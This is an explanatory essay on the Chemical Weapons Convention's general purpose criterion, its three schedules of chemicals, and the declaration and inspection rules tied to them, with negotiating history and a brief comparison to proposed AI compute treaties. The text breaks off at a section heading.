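# The general purpose criterion and the scheduled chemicals of the Chemical Weapons Convention

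## What the Convention bans and how its two parts fit together

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) is a disarmament treaty that bans its members from developing, producing, acquiring, stockpiling, transferring or using chemical weapons, and requires them to destroy any they own. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, implements the treaty. The Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, adopted the text on 3 September 1992, according to the OPCW's *Status of Participation in the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2018). States began signing it on 13 January 1993, and it took effect on 29 April 1997.

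Nearly every country has joined the Convention. The Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, counts 193 member states. Israel has signed the Convention but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have done neither.

Members promise "never under any circumstances" to do what the Convention bans. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, an official American commentary, explains that this phrase rules out retaliation with chemical weapons, even by a state that has been attacked with them, and that it covers civil wars and state-sponsored terrorism as well as wars between states. The earlier Geneva Protocol of 1925 covered only use in war. Because of the reservations that states attached to the Protocol, it amounted for the United States to a promise not to use chemical weapons first.

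On 7 July 2023 the OPCW confirmed that the last declared stockpile, in the United States, had been destroyed, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)*. This did not cover undeclared weapons. Later that year the members adopted measures against Syria because it continued to possess and use chemical weapons and had failed to destroy those it had not declared.

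The OPCW's highest authority is the Conference of the States Parties, where every member has a seat. It meets yearly, and in 2021 it took away Syria's vote. The Executive Council supervises the agency's work and deals with doubts about compliance. The Conference elects the Council's 41 members for two-year terms. According to the OPCW's *Executive Council*, the membership has to reflect geography, the importance of each country's chemical industry, and political and security interests. The Technical Secretariat, under a Director-General, employs the inspectors. The Scientific Advisory Board, a group of independent experts, advises on developments in science and technology that bear on the treaty.

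### Why chemicals are hard to ban

Chlorine disinfects drinking water, and manufacturers use it to make plastics and medicines, but armies used it to kill in the First World War. According to the OPCW's fact sheet *What Is A Chemical Weapon?* (July 2000), chlorine, phosgene and hydrogen cyanide all served as weapons in that war and are all key ingredients in numerous commercial products. The usual term for such substances is "dual-use". Unlike most toxic chemicals, the nerve agent sarin has virtually no legitimate peaceful use, so a state that made it in bulk would struggle to give an innocent explanation.

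If the Convention had only listed forbidden substances, the negotiators would have had to choose between banning chlorine, which waterworks use to treat water, and leaving one of the main gases of the First World War a lawful weapon. The list would also have become outdated as new chemicals were developed, because the negotiators could name only the ones they knew about.

A rule that covered only finished poison gas would miss binary munitions, which keep two components separate until shortly before firing. The component stored inside the shell may not be lethal by itself. But as the OPCW explains in the fact sheet, the negotiators had to make the definition as comprehensive as possible without hindering legitimate chemistry or restricting any member's right to keep conventional weapons and the systems that deliver them.

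### A ban by purpose, inspections by list

The Convention combines two answers to this problem. One is a ban based on what a chemical is for, whatever it is made of. Diplomats call this rule the general purpose criterion, or "purpose test" for short, and it is in Article II, whose text the OPCW publishes. It covers every toxic chemical, meaning any chemical whose action on life processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. It also covers every precursor, meaning any reactant that takes part at any stage in producing a toxic chemical. Any of these is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. The permitted purposes are peaceful uses, protection, law enforcement, and military uses that do not depend on poisoning anyone.

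*What is a chemical weapon?*, a 2018 post on the disarmament blog The Trench, stresses that the treaty prohibits toxic chemicals by default, with permitted purposes as the exception. A toxic chemical is a weapon if its holder has no permitted purpose for it, and nobody has to show that it is a recognised war gas.

The condition about type and quantity helps in judging compliance, because a stock of chemicals is easier to observe than an intention. US officials give an example in their commentary: law enforcement is a permitted purpose, but a police force could not use nerve gas to capture escaping prisoners, since that type of chemical does not fit the purpose. Similarly, a laboratory that tests gas masks could not justify a warehouse full of nerve agent, because that is far more than the tests require.

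The definition is deliberately broad. According to the US commentary, it is meant to cover "all known and unknown, and future toxic chemicals" unless a permitted purpose justifies both their type and quantity.

But with a ban that broad, inspectors wouldn't know where to start, because almost every chemical plant handles something toxic. So the Convention adds input-based verification, which means checking compliance by monitoring listed materials, equipment or resources. The lists are three "schedules" of chemicals in an annex. NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide by India's national authority for the Convention, says the chemicals were selected by toxicity, history of use in warfare and commercial utility. Each member sends the OPCW a declaration with information on the plants that produce, process or consume scheduled chemicals. Inspectors then visit such plants to check whether the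 declaration is accurate and complete. The OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* describes these routine inspections as cooperative events in which inspection teams "do not adopt an investigative approach".

Verification extends to some chemicals outside the schedules. Inspectors can visit some plants that make unscheduled organic chemicals. A member must also declare and destroy every chemical weapon it has, whether or not the chemical inside is on a schedule, although compliance initially depends on the member declaring its weapons honestly.

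The farthest-reaching instrument is the challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any site in a member state, declared or undeclared, at another member's request. The inspected state may not refuse, and the Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority, or 31 of its 41 members. A challenge inspection can therefore apply to any activity the ban covers, but only if a government suspects a violation and is willing to accuse another government of it.

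### One chemical, two treatments

Chlorine is not on the schedules, but the purpose test still covers it. A waterworks may lawfully keep cylinders of chlorine to disinfect the water supply, because that purpose is peaceful and the type and amount are consistent with it. If somebody then takes a cylinder in order to gas people, the chlorine in it becomes a chemical weapon before any is released, even though the chemical itself has not changed.

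The schedules do not apply in either case, because chlorine is on none of the three lists. Chlorine is also an element, not an organic compound, so the extra rule for unscheduled organic chemicals does not cover it, and inspectors do not routinely check how much of it a site holds.

The Trench post gives two reasons for leaving chlorine off the schedules. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, no negotiator believed that anyone would again choose it as a weapon. And the world produces, trades and consumes more than 55 million tonnes of it a year, too much for any inspection scheme to handle. The first reason no longer holds, because the OPCW now cites chlorine as an unscheduled chemical of security concern that attackers have recently used. The second still looks sound, so it is hard to call the omission a simple mistake.

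National authorities have to cover what the inspectors do not. The Convention requires each member to adopt the "necessary measures" to restrict toxic chemicals and precursors, scheduled or not, to permitted purposes. The OPCW suggests reporting requirements, codes of practice and export controls as examples, but leaves much of the choice to governments. Each member must also make the forbidden conduct a crime, so that its courts can try individuals and companies. This description of the duties comes from the OPCW, which oversees them, and does not cover how well states perform them.

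For sarin, the Convention's two parts have nearly the same effect. Sarin is on Schedule 1, the strictest list, and hardly anyone has a permitted use for it. The few who do, such as laboratories working on protection against chemical weapons, may have only small amounts under close supervision.

### The "banned list"

The schedules are the most visible part of the system, and people often mistake them for the ban itself. In November 2019 the members agreed to add Novichok agents, a group of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War, to Schedule 1. Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog adds Novichok to banned list* (2019) described the decision in its opening sentence as an update to the members' "list of banned substances".

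The Convention has no exhaustive list of banned chemicals. Novichok agents are toxic chemicals, so it had prohibited them as weapons since it took effect in 1997, 22 years before they were added to a schedule. If the ban covered only scheduled chemicals, the treaty would have allowed the substance used to poison the former Russian double agent Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury in March 2018. (Britain accused Russia of the attack; Moscow denied it.) The negotiators had guarded against this reading. Just before the lists, the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* states that "these Schedules do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

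In 2019, the members changed the verification rules. Once the amendment took effect, they had to declare any activity with the newly listed agents and open it to inspectors. In the same news report, Fernando Arias, then the OPCW's Director-General, correctly described the change as an update to the Annex on Chemicals and did not mention a new ban.

The agency's word "banned" is a fair description of Schedule 1 chemicals in ordinary commerce, because the Convention tightly limits their production and transfer. It is wrong for Schedule 3, whose criteria include chemicals that industry may lawfully produce "in large commercial quantities" for permitted purposes. A toxic chemical that appears on no schedule is still a chemical weapon if it is intended for a prohibited purpose.

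Governments are prone to the same confusion, or find it useful. US officials predicted in their commentary that most members would "likely focus on the Schedules" when deciding which agents count as chemical weapons, even though Article II settles the question. The Trench post, which is one specialist's reading of Russian diplomacy, says that Russia tends to emphasise the schedules over the purpose test and that this informs its position on chlorine. The post responded to repeated questions, after the April 2018 attack on the Syrian town of Douma, about whether chlorine is a chemical weapon at all.

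So the Convention forbids far more than its inspectors routinely look for. How much that gap matters depends on what each part achieves in practice, and on how the system has coped when attackers used chemicals not on any schedule. The answer is also relevant to artificial intelligence. Most proposals for an AI treaty would limit an input, training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. But the harms they are meant to prevent depend on what people build a model to do and what it can do once built. It is harder to say whether states could prohibit some kinds of AI by pairing a ban on purposes with checks on inputs, as they did for chemicals, but the chemical record is the best place to start.

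## What the treaty text says and why negotiators wrote it that way

The Convention sets out members' obligations in Article I, and these depend on the definitions in Article II. Article I, reprinted in NTI's *CWC Text Excerpts*, bans making, holding, transferring and using chemical weapons. It also bans military preparations to use them, and helping, encouraging or inducing anyone else to do any of these things. Members must destroy their stockpiles, their weapons plants and any chemical weapons they abandoned on another member's territory.

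Nearly all of these duties concern "chemical weapons", which Article II defines. A government that stores two hundred drums of a toxic chemical may be running an ordinary warehouse or violating the treaty, depending on whether the drums meet that definition.

### The definition, clause by clause

Paragraph 1 of Article II has three parts, which apply "together or separately". Part (a) deals with the chemicals. In the OPCW's published text, "toxic chemicals and their precursors" are chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". This exception holds only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes".

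Part (b) adds munitions and devices "specifically designed to cause death or other harm" by releasing those chemicals. Part (c) adds equipment specifically designed for use directly in connection with such munitions.

Under the words "together or separately", a state that keeps its nerve agent in one depot and its empty gas shells in another has two stocks of chemical weapons, even if nobody ever brings them together. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* says that even an empty spray tank counts if somebody designed it to spread such agents. The words "specifically designed" exclude ordinary military hardware. A howitzer can fire gas shells, but it also fires conventional ones, so its owner may keep it. American officials read "directly" in part (c) more narrowly, as meaning "solely", but this is only one government's interpretation.

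Paragraph 2 defines a toxic chemical by the harm it does to living things through "its chemical action on life processes", which leaves out substances that injure by blast or heat. Temporary incapacitation is enough, so the definition includes agents meant to disable people without killing them. It also includes riot control agents such as tear gas, as Chayes, Meselson and Smith argued in *Proposed Guidelines on the Status of Riot Control Agents*. The definition applies regardless of a chemical's origin or where it forms, so it covers toxins, which are poisons made by living organisms, and the product of a binary shell, which forms only inside the munition.

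The definition mentions humans and animals but not plants. India's NACWC concludes that it excludes herbicides. The OPCW's fact sheet gives a more careful reading, under which a chemical sold as a weedkiller can still be a chemical weapon if its holder intends it for a prohibited purpose.

Paragraph 2 sets no minimum toxicity, and the definition of a precursor in paragraph 3 is just as broad because it includes the words "at any stage". Read literally, those words cover the whole chain of manufacture, including some of the most common raw materials in industry. The wording is tolerable only because the exception for permitted purposes excludes almost all of those materials.

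Paragraph 9 lists the permitted purposes under four headings:

- Peaceful purposes include industry, agriculture, research and medicine.
- Protective purposes must relate directly to protection against toxic chemicals or chemical weapons.
- Military purposes must have no connection with chemical weapons, and must not depend on a chemical's toxicity as a method of warfare. The US commentary gives fuels, lubricants and cleaners as examples.
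- Law enforcement includes domestic riot control, and members have argued about its limits ever since.

As the OPCW's fact sheet points out, the Convention never states what "chemical weapons purposes" are, and treats every purpose outside paragraph 9 as one. Because toxic chemicals count as weapons by default, the ban covers a new one from the day somebody first makes it, without any new rule, unless its maker has a purpose that paragraph 9 allows.

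### Intent, type and quantity

A toxic chemical or precursor escapes the definition only if three statements are all true:

1. The holder intends it for a permitted purpose.
2. It is a type of chemical that suits that purpose.
3. The quantity suits that purpose.

If any of them is false, the chemical is a weapon.

The first statement is about intent. The other two are what NACWC calls the "objective element" of the definition, which protects against abuse of the intent element. For example, it is hard to explain why a peaceful project needs forty tonnes of a chemical when similar projects use forty kilograms.

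Comparing the size of a stock with its stated purpose can expose a false claim about intent, but it cannot prove that a claim is true. A stock far too large for its stated purpose fails the test even if the holder is sincere. But a stock of a sensible size may still be a weapon. If a chemist means to poison somebody with a few grams from the laboratory shelf, those grams are a chemical weapon, even though the laboratory could easily justify having them.

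Paragraph 1 contains no figures, so governments have to judge case by case what is consistent with a given purpose. The paragraph also leaves open whose intention counts. A ministry, a factory manager and a thief may all have handled the same drum of chemicals for different purposes, and whose purpose counts matters once national criminal statutes copy the definition.

### Three invented cases

Suppose a town's waterworks keeps forty cylinders of chlorine, about two months' supply. The cylinders are lawful because disinfecting water is a peaceful purpose, chlorine is a standard disinfectant, and two months' supply is a reasonable reserve.

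Suppose an army takes one of the cylinders and fills shells that it has designed to release the gas over enemy trenches. Paragraph 9 does not list this use among the permitted purposes, so the army's intent makes the chlorine a chemical weapon, although one cylinder is a small amount. The shells are also chemical weapons under part (b), even before the army fills them. A launcher built only for these shells falls under part (c), but an ordinary gun that can also fire them does not.

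The third case is a laboratory that studies antidotes. It tells inspectors that it uses five grams of a highly toxic chemical a year, but they find 500 kilograms in its store. Medical research is a permitted purpose, and the type of chemical is consistent with it because nobody can test an antidote without the poison. But at the stated rate, the stock would last 100,000 years. That quantity alone rules out the exception, so the inspectors do not have to establish what the director intended.

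Real disputes would be less one-sided. If the laboratory held three years' supply, it could cite bulk discounts or an unreliable supplier, and Article II does not specify how much extra stock is allowed. The text also does not specify whether all of an excessive stock becomes a weapon or only the surplus.

### From a ban on use to a ban on possession

The law of chemical warfare referred to purpose before the First World War. A declaration at the 1899 Hague conference banned projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. The ban applied only to projectiles, and it did not prevent the use of gas in the war. *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bernauer, 1990), a guide to the Geneva talks published by UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, puts gas casualties in the war at about 1.3 million, 100,000 of them fatal.

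In 1925 the American delegation at a conference in Geneva proposed banning the export of chemical weapons. Many governments objected that this would favour the countries that could already make them. A ban on production also had too little support. The conference settled for the Geneva Protocol, which prohibits the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" and of analogous liquids, materials or devices.

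A ban on making and keeping chemical weapons needs a purpose test, because a stored chemical may be intended for an industrial use such as making dyes. A ban on use alone doesn't need one, since an army that fires gas at people has shown its purpose. Experts at the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, worked on this problem for several years after 1925. According to The Trench, the purpose test first appeared in full in the draft treaty considered at the League's disarmament conference, which opened in February 1932. The conference failed, and the draft never became law.

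The English version of the Geneva Protocol has "other gases" where the French has "similaires" (similar), and in 1930 Britain pointed out that the two might cover different things. The argument over whether the Protocol covered tear gas and herbicides became serious when the United States used both on a large scale in Vietnam. In 1969 the UN General Assembly adopted a definition that covered chemicals employed "because of their toxic effects on man, animals and plants". The vote was 80 to 3, but it did not settle the matter because 36 states abstained, including most Western ones.

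### The parallel clause in the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was the first treaty in force to ban possession on the basis of purpose. According to the US commentary's summary, Article I covers biological agents and toxins whose type and quantity are not justified by preventive medicine, protection or another peaceful purpose. It also covers weapons and equipment designed to use them for hostile purposes or in armed conflict.

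The chemical negotiators borrowed the approach but changed it in two ways. The biological clause requires a justification for the type and quantity of the agents themselves, but does not mention the holder's intention. The Chemical Weapons Convention explicitly refers to intention and adds type and quantity as a further condition. It also permits more purposes, including law enforcement and some military uses, because armies and police forces have everyday uses for toxic chemicals but not for anthrax.

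The biological treaty has no lists of agents and no inspectors. As Bernauer explains, the United States and Britain thought biological weapons were too unpredictable to be worth much in battle. They reasoned that a state that cheated would gain little, so they saw no need for strict verification. They took the opposite view of chemical weapons, which armies had used repeatedly, and insisted that a chemical treaty had to wait until governments agreed on how to verify compliance. The other delegations accepted separate treaties on condition that talks on chemical weapons would continue, and Article IX of the biological treaty commits its members to continuing them.

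### Thresholds, formulas and closed lists

The chemical talks took another twenty years. Bernauer's account, which cites hundreds of official papers, is the best single guide to the first seventeen. Those papers show which options the delegations had before them and what reasons they gave, but show less about what they privately wanted. Bernauer finished writing at the end of 1989, so the last changes have to be traced through later drafts.

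Several Western governments doubted at first that a complete ban was possible. Industry made and used huge amounts of dual-use chemicals, and these governments feared that inspections covering all of them would either fail or disrupt companies. They proposed starting with part of the problem, such as the most toxic agents. In July 1974 the American and Soviet leaders agreed to work on a treaty about the "most dangerous, lethal means of chemical warfare".

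Any partial ban needed a way to separate the chemicals it covered from those it didn't, and delegations suggested several. The favourite was a toxicity test. Laboratories would give a chemical to test animals, find the dose that killed half of them, and compare it with two agreed thresholds, one separating pure warfare agents from dual-use chemicals and the other separating dual-use chemicals from harmless ones. Every country could apply the same test, and it would also work for chemicals that nobody had yet invented.

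But toxicity turned out to be a poor guide to which chemicals could be used as weapons. Some components of binary munitions are not very toxic until they mix, and incapacitating agents may not be very toxic either. Several delegations added that a less poisonous chemical can still be an effective weapon against people who have no protection or medical care. Toxicity measurements were also hard to compare, because scientists in different countries had used different methods, and the delegations did not adopt standard procedures until 1982. At the end of the decade, some delegations thought the top threshold might have to change so that sulphur mustard, one of the main gases of the First World War, would fall into the top category.

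West Germany wanted to supplement toxicity with a score for military usefulness that would reflect properties such as shelf life. Others proposed defining whole families of chemicals by their general structure. This could cover some future agents, but Hungary objected that it could never cover them all.

Japan was the leading advocate of lists. It proposed one for chemicals with no use except as weapons, one for dual-use chemicals, and one for other dangerous chemicals and the components of binary weapons. The model was the UN's 1961 convention on narcotic drugs, which also lists substances. But somebody would have to keep the lists up to date, and they might never be complete. The supporters of a step-by-step treaty knew this, and their plans still applied the purpose test to chemicals that no list mentioned.

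Many governments feared that a partial ban would push military research towards whatever the treaty left out, and this was the strongest argument against any closed category. Poland argued that a first-stage treaty would be useless if it omitted binary weapons, which the United States was then thinking of producing. A complete ban might also never follow once the great powers had the part they wanted.

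In August 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union reported that they had agreed on a comprehensive ban. Their formula covered several classes of toxic chemicals and their precursors, except for those intended for permitted purposes and of suitable types and quantities. This wording is very close to Article II. The toxicity classes stayed in the draft for another ten years, and in 1989 delegates were discussing a fourth class for "ultra-toxic" chemicals. The final definition of a toxic chemical includes none of these classes and has no numerical threshold.

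### Lists for the inspectors

During the 1980s, negotiators returned to lists of chemicals, this time to determine which factories inspectors should visit. Bernauer describes Article II as "very general" and in need of something to make it operational, especially for checking that the chemical industry was not producing weapons. In 1989, on Sweden's initiative, the negotiators moved some of the technical definitions from Article II to a new Annex on Chemicals, which also contained the lists and the guidelines for revising them.

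Later drafts confirm that the lists were for verification. In one revision, the Conference on Disarmament described the listed precursors as those "identified for monitoring". In the next, it described the listed toxic chemicals as those "identified for the application of verification measures", the phrase now in the treaty. Under both versions, an unlisted chemical could still be a weapon.

Keeping the lists separate from the ban also made the treaty easier to maintain. Bernauer notes that updating a list would be less cumbersome than amending Article II. Under the final text, according to NACWC, an amendment to the articles requires a special conference, a majority of all members in favour and no votes against, while changes to the Annex on Chemicals go through a simpler procedure. If the lists had defined the ban, each new agent would have remained legal until a decision was made to add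 it, even under the simpler procedure.

The chemical industry cared mainly about inspections. It joined the discussion late, when a treaty suddenly looked likely. In October 1987 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members accounted for about 90% of American production, announced its support for the Convention. In return it wanted protection for trade secrets. It opposed any expansion of the planned checks on civilian plants and said a foolproof system of routine inspection was not feasible. European and Japanese associations took similar positions.

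In September 1989 representatives of the world's chemical industry met officials from 66 states in Canberra and jointly endorsed a global ban on chemical weapons for the first time. They also asked for free and non-discriminatory trade in chemicals. Developing countries wanted this too, and many of them suspected that rich states would use export controls to keep technology from them.

A ban based on purpose places little burden on companies, because they have no wish to make weapons, but inspections cost money and may reveal a process to a competitor. Lists of chemicals limited inspections to plants that could be identified in advance. No document in Bernauer's account shows that industry demanded this exact division between an open ban and limited inspections, but the smaller burden would explain why companies could accept it.

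### The purpose test as the treaty's core

*The Chemical Weapons Convention was a long time in the making* (Walker 2022) describes the purpose test as the core of the definition and one of the negotiators' key achievements. Walker, who worked on arms control at the British Foreign Office from 1985 to 2020, argues that the test made the Convention "future proof" because it applies to toxic chemicals that nobody had discovered when the treaty was written. The same view appears in the US commentary.

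The treaty text supports these views, although they come from governments and officials who helped create the treaty and might be expected to praise it. If the members deleted all three schedules, the treaty would lose only its inspections, and every duty in Article I would stand. Without the purpose test, however, Article I would no longer have a definition of what it bans, even if the schedules remained.

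The general purpose criterion also applies to factories. Under paragraph 8 of Article II, a chemical weapons production facility is a plant that makes chemicals on Schedule 1, the strictest list, or any other chemical that could serve as a weapon and has no permitted use above one tonne a year. A state therefore could not keep a weapons factory by making an unlisted chemical there. As members prepared for the Convention's first full review, UNIDIR's *The CWC Review Conference* (2002) noted concerns about how well the Convention dealt with novel chemicals. The definition of a chemical weapon already extended the prohibition to these chemicals, although the schedules did not list them.

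However, "future proof" describes only what the Convention forbids, and forbidding chemical weapons has not always prevented their use. Walker acknowledges in the same article that Syria used them persistently after the treaty came into force.

### The objection that nobody can inspect an intention

The negotiators knew that inspectors could sample a tank's contents but could not measure what the owner planned to do with them. Bernauer concedes that intentions are difficult to assess and presents quantity as a possible proxy. The delegations of the 1970s never agreed on particular quantities, however, and the final definition has none, so two governments can reach opposite conclusions about the same stock.

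Quantity is also the strongest evidence of a weapons purpose when a chemical has few peaceful uses, which is when inspectors need that evidence least. Hardly anybody has a legitimate use for nerve agent, so a few hundred kilograms would be damning. But if industry consumes a chemical by the tonne, the amount needed for an attack would go unnoticed in the ordinary stock of a single plant. Inspectors then need other evidence, such as a purpose-built munition, a document or a witness, and sometimes the only evidence is the attack itself.

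This seriously limits what inspections can find. It would justify dropping the purpose test only if a treaty should never forbid what inspectors cannot confirm, a principle the negotiators rejected. Sweden had long wanted to ban military preparations for chemical warfare, such as planning and training. Critics replied that the ban would be hard to define and almost impossible to verify, because soldiers who intend to use gas need the same masks and suits as soldiers who expect to be attacked with it. The negotiators put the ban in Article I anyway, in nearly the words Sweden had proposed. According to the US commentary, the ban was meant to make it harder for a state to build up a secret capability or break out of the treaty quickly.

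A closed list would have been easier for inspectors to check, but a state could have obeyed the treaty while arming itself with chemicals that weren't on it. Under the purpose test, such a state is in breach from the start, and other members can accuse it as soon as they have evidence, without first having to agree that its weapon belongs on a list.

The Biological Weapons Convention has a purpose clause but no schedules or inspection system. By the late 1990s its members were considering a legally binding instrument to make it more effective. The chemical treaty was the obvious precedent, and *The CWC Verification Regime* (Perry Robinson, 1998) examined what that treaty's inspection system implied for biotechnology and pharmaceutical companies.

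## The three schedules and the inspection rules attached to them

The Annex on Chemicals begins with guidelines for assigning chemicals to the three schedules, which follow and contain 47 entries in total. The annex is as legally binding as the treaty's articles, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*. The Verification Annex sets out what members must declare and which sites inspectors may visit.

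Each schedule lists toxic chemicals in part A and precursors, the ingredients for making toxic chemicals, in part B. According to the OPCW's *Scheduled chemicals and riot control agents* (2024), a guide for diplomats, Schedule 1 has twelve entries for toxic chemicals, including sarin, sulphur mustard and ricin, and four for precursors. Schedule 3 has four toxic chemicals and thirteen precursors. Manufacturers use one of those precursors, triethanolamine, in personal care and car products.

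### What puts a chemical on a schedule

The guidelines trade off two considerations: how dangerous a chemical would be in the hands of a weapon maker, and how much legitimate industry depends on it. The OPCW's text gives these criteria:

- **Schedule 1** is for chemicals with "little or no use" for permitted purposes. Somebody may have developed, produced, stockpiled or used the chemical as a weapon, or it may pose a "high risk" for another reason. For example, its structure may closely resemble that of a toxic chemical already on Schedule 1, it may be toxic enough and otherwise suitable for a weapon, or it may be the precursor for the last step in making a Schedule 1 chemical.
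- **Schedule 2** is for chemicals that pose a "significant risk" but that industry does not produce in large commercial quantities. They include toxic chemicals that could serve as weapons, and precursors that matter in making chemicals on Schedule 1 or in part A of Schedule 2.
- **Schedule 3** is for chemicals that industry may produce in large commercial quantities. They include some that armies have used as weapons, others that pose a "risk" because of their toxicity, and precursors that matter in making chemicals on Schedule 1 or in part B of Schedule 2.

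The Chemical Weapons Convention uses weaker wording for the toxicity criterion from Schedule 1 to Schedule 3. A Schedule 1 chemical has properties that "would" enable its use as a weapon, while the word is "could" for Schedule 2 and "might" for Schedule 3.

The negotiators put phosgene on Schedule 3 because industry uses it to make foams, coatings and plastics. Its history as a weapon would be enough to qualify it for Schedule 1, but the Schedule 1 rules would then bar any country from holding more than one tonne.

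Members must take these criteria "into account", but the guidelines don't assign them weights or give figures for toxicity or "large commercial quantities". Two governments could therefore agree on all the facts about a chemical and still disagree about which schedule, if any, it belongs in.

### Single chemicals and families

An entry can name one chemical or describe a family. Each of the 17 entries on Schedule 3 names a single chemical, while several on Schedules 1 and 2 describe families. A family entry specifies a common chemical core and how other parts of the molecule may vary. Every combination it allows counts as listed unless the annex exempts it. If one part could vary in four ways and another in fifty, a single entry would cover 200 chemicals.

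Because the schedules include families of chemicals, they can cover a chemical before anybody has made it. Families also make the schedules harder to use, because companies usually identify a substance by its registry number from the Chemical Abstracts Service, which catalogues known chemicals. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board has advised against relying on these numbers alone to decide whether a schedule covers a chemical.

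The OPCW publishes a handbook of the scheduled chemicals that states have declared. The 2024 edition lists 2,236 chemicals declared from 1997 to the end of 2023, according to NACWC's *Handbook on Chemicals*. The OPCW's online database contains 35,942 scheduled chemicals, so states have declared only about 6 per cent of them. Most of the rest are probably family members that nobody makes in declarable amounts, or at all.

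### The rules for each schedule

The Verification Annex sets different rules for each schedule and for a fourth category, plants that make unscheduled organic chemicals in bulk. The table lists the legal requirements, but not how well governments follow them.

| Category | Quantity limit | Who must declare | When inspectors may visit | Trade with non-members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 1 tonne per country at any time, and 1 tonne acquired per year | Production facilities, except laboratories making under 100 g a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes | Any declared facility | Banned |
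| Schedule 2 | None | Sites with plants that produce, process or consume more than 1 kg of BZ, 100 kg of another part A chemical, or 1 tonne of a part B chemical in a year | Above 10 kg, 1 tonne and 10 tonnes respectively | Banned since April 2000 |
| Schedule 3 | None | Sites producing more than 30 tonnes of a chemical in a year | Above 200 tonnes in total, counting each chemical that exceeds 30 tonnes | Allowed, if the recipient state certifies the end use |
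| Unscheduled organic chemicals | None | Sites producing more than 200 tonnes in total in a year, or with a plant producing more than 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Above 200 tonnes in total, or 200 tonnes of one such chemical at a single plant | No special rule |

Schedule 1 is the only schedule that limits the quantity of its chemicals members may hold. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Schedule 1 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, a reprint of the treaty text, allows members to hold these chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, which are fewer than the purposes Article II permits.

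A country that makes Schedule 1 chemicals normally does so at one small-scale facility, where no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres. The country may also approve one other facility to make up to 10 kg a year for protective purposes, and others to make up to 10 kg a year each for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals. Before one member sends a Schedule 1 chemical to another, both must normally give the OPCW 30 days' notice. The recipient may not pass it on to a third country.

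At facilities other than the main one, inspectors check that quantities are "consistent with needs for the declared purpose". The phrase resembles the wording of Article II, and this check is the closest that routine inspection comes to applying the purpose test directly.

*Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, the treaty text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, covers plants that process or consume a Schedule 2 chemical as well as those that produce it. The strictest threshold is for BZ, an incapacitating agent that acts on the central nervous system. Companies must declare a site at one-tenth of the quantity that makes it subject to inspection, so the OPCW knows about many sites that its inspectors have no routine right to visit.

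Inspectors at a Schedule 2 site check that nobody is making undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals, that the declared amounts are right, and that nobody has diverted Schedule 2 chemicals to a prohibited activity. On the first visit they also assess how risky the site is, including how easily its owner could convert it to producing toxic chemicals and filling weapons with them. The country gets at least 48 hours' notice, and the visit may last up to 96 hours.

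The Schedule 3 rules, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Schedule 3 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, are less strict. Only producers have to declare their sites, although governments must also report national totals for imports and exports. Inspectors check the declaration and look for Schedule 1 chemicals, but checking for diversion is not a stated aim. The country gets 120 hours' notice, the visit lasts no more than 24 hours unless both sides agree to extend it, and inspectors see the plant's records only if the country agrees.

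The OPCW generally checks a chemical less closely the more industry uses it, so inspections are weakest for the chemicals that would be easiest to pass off as meant for legitimate use.

The trade rules put pressure on countries outside the treaty, whose companies cannot buy Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals from members. They also let the OPCW check one country's reported exports against another's reported imports. The figures often failed to match, partly because governments had no agreed understanding of "import" and "export". According to the WTO, the treaty's members decided in 2008 that, for declarations, an import means the physical movement of scheduled chemicals into a country's territory.

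### Plants that make unlisted chemicals

Routine verification also covers a fourth category outside the three schedules, "discrete organic chemicals", which is a very broad class of carbon compounds. According to NACWC, the class excludes pure hydrocarbons, explosives, metal carbonates, and the oxides and sulphides of carbon.

Declarations of these plants are meant to identify facilities that could produce chemical warfare agents or precursors, according to a proposed American rule, *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*. The UK government (2016) similarly cites the plants' "versatile production capabilities" in its guidance on inspections. Plants making chemicals that contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine have a lower declaration threshold. Many of the nerve agents on Schedule 1 contain phosphorus, and sulphur mustard contains sulphur.

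*Regime for Other Chemical Production Facilities*, a reprint of the treaty text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires a government to declare only each site's name, owner, location and main activities, the approximate number of relevant plants, and a broad range for total output. The government doesn't have to identify the individual chemicals.

Inspectors visit to check that the site's activities match this information and, in particular, that nobody there is making Schedule 1 chemicals. They may take samples to look for undeclared scheduled chemicals. The lists therefore still largely determine what inspectors look for, even though they do not determine which of these sites inspectors can visit. An inspection could catch a plant that had switched to making sarin, but it is much less suited to finding a weapon made from an unscheduled chemical.

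The OPCW selects sites at random, with weights for geographical balance and for what it knows about each site. The number of visits also has a ceiling, which applies to Schedule 3 sites and these other plants together. If a country has declared *n* such sites, the most inspections it can receive in a year is:

3 + 0.05 × *n*, or 20, whichever is lower.

A country with 100 sites can receive up to eight inspections a year. The limit reaches 20 at 340 sites and stays there, so a country with 1,000 sites would average at least 50 years between visits to each site. In its *Guidelines for filling-up declaration forms*, NACWC tells Indian companies in this category that they can usually expect an inspection no more than once in ten years.

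### A worked example

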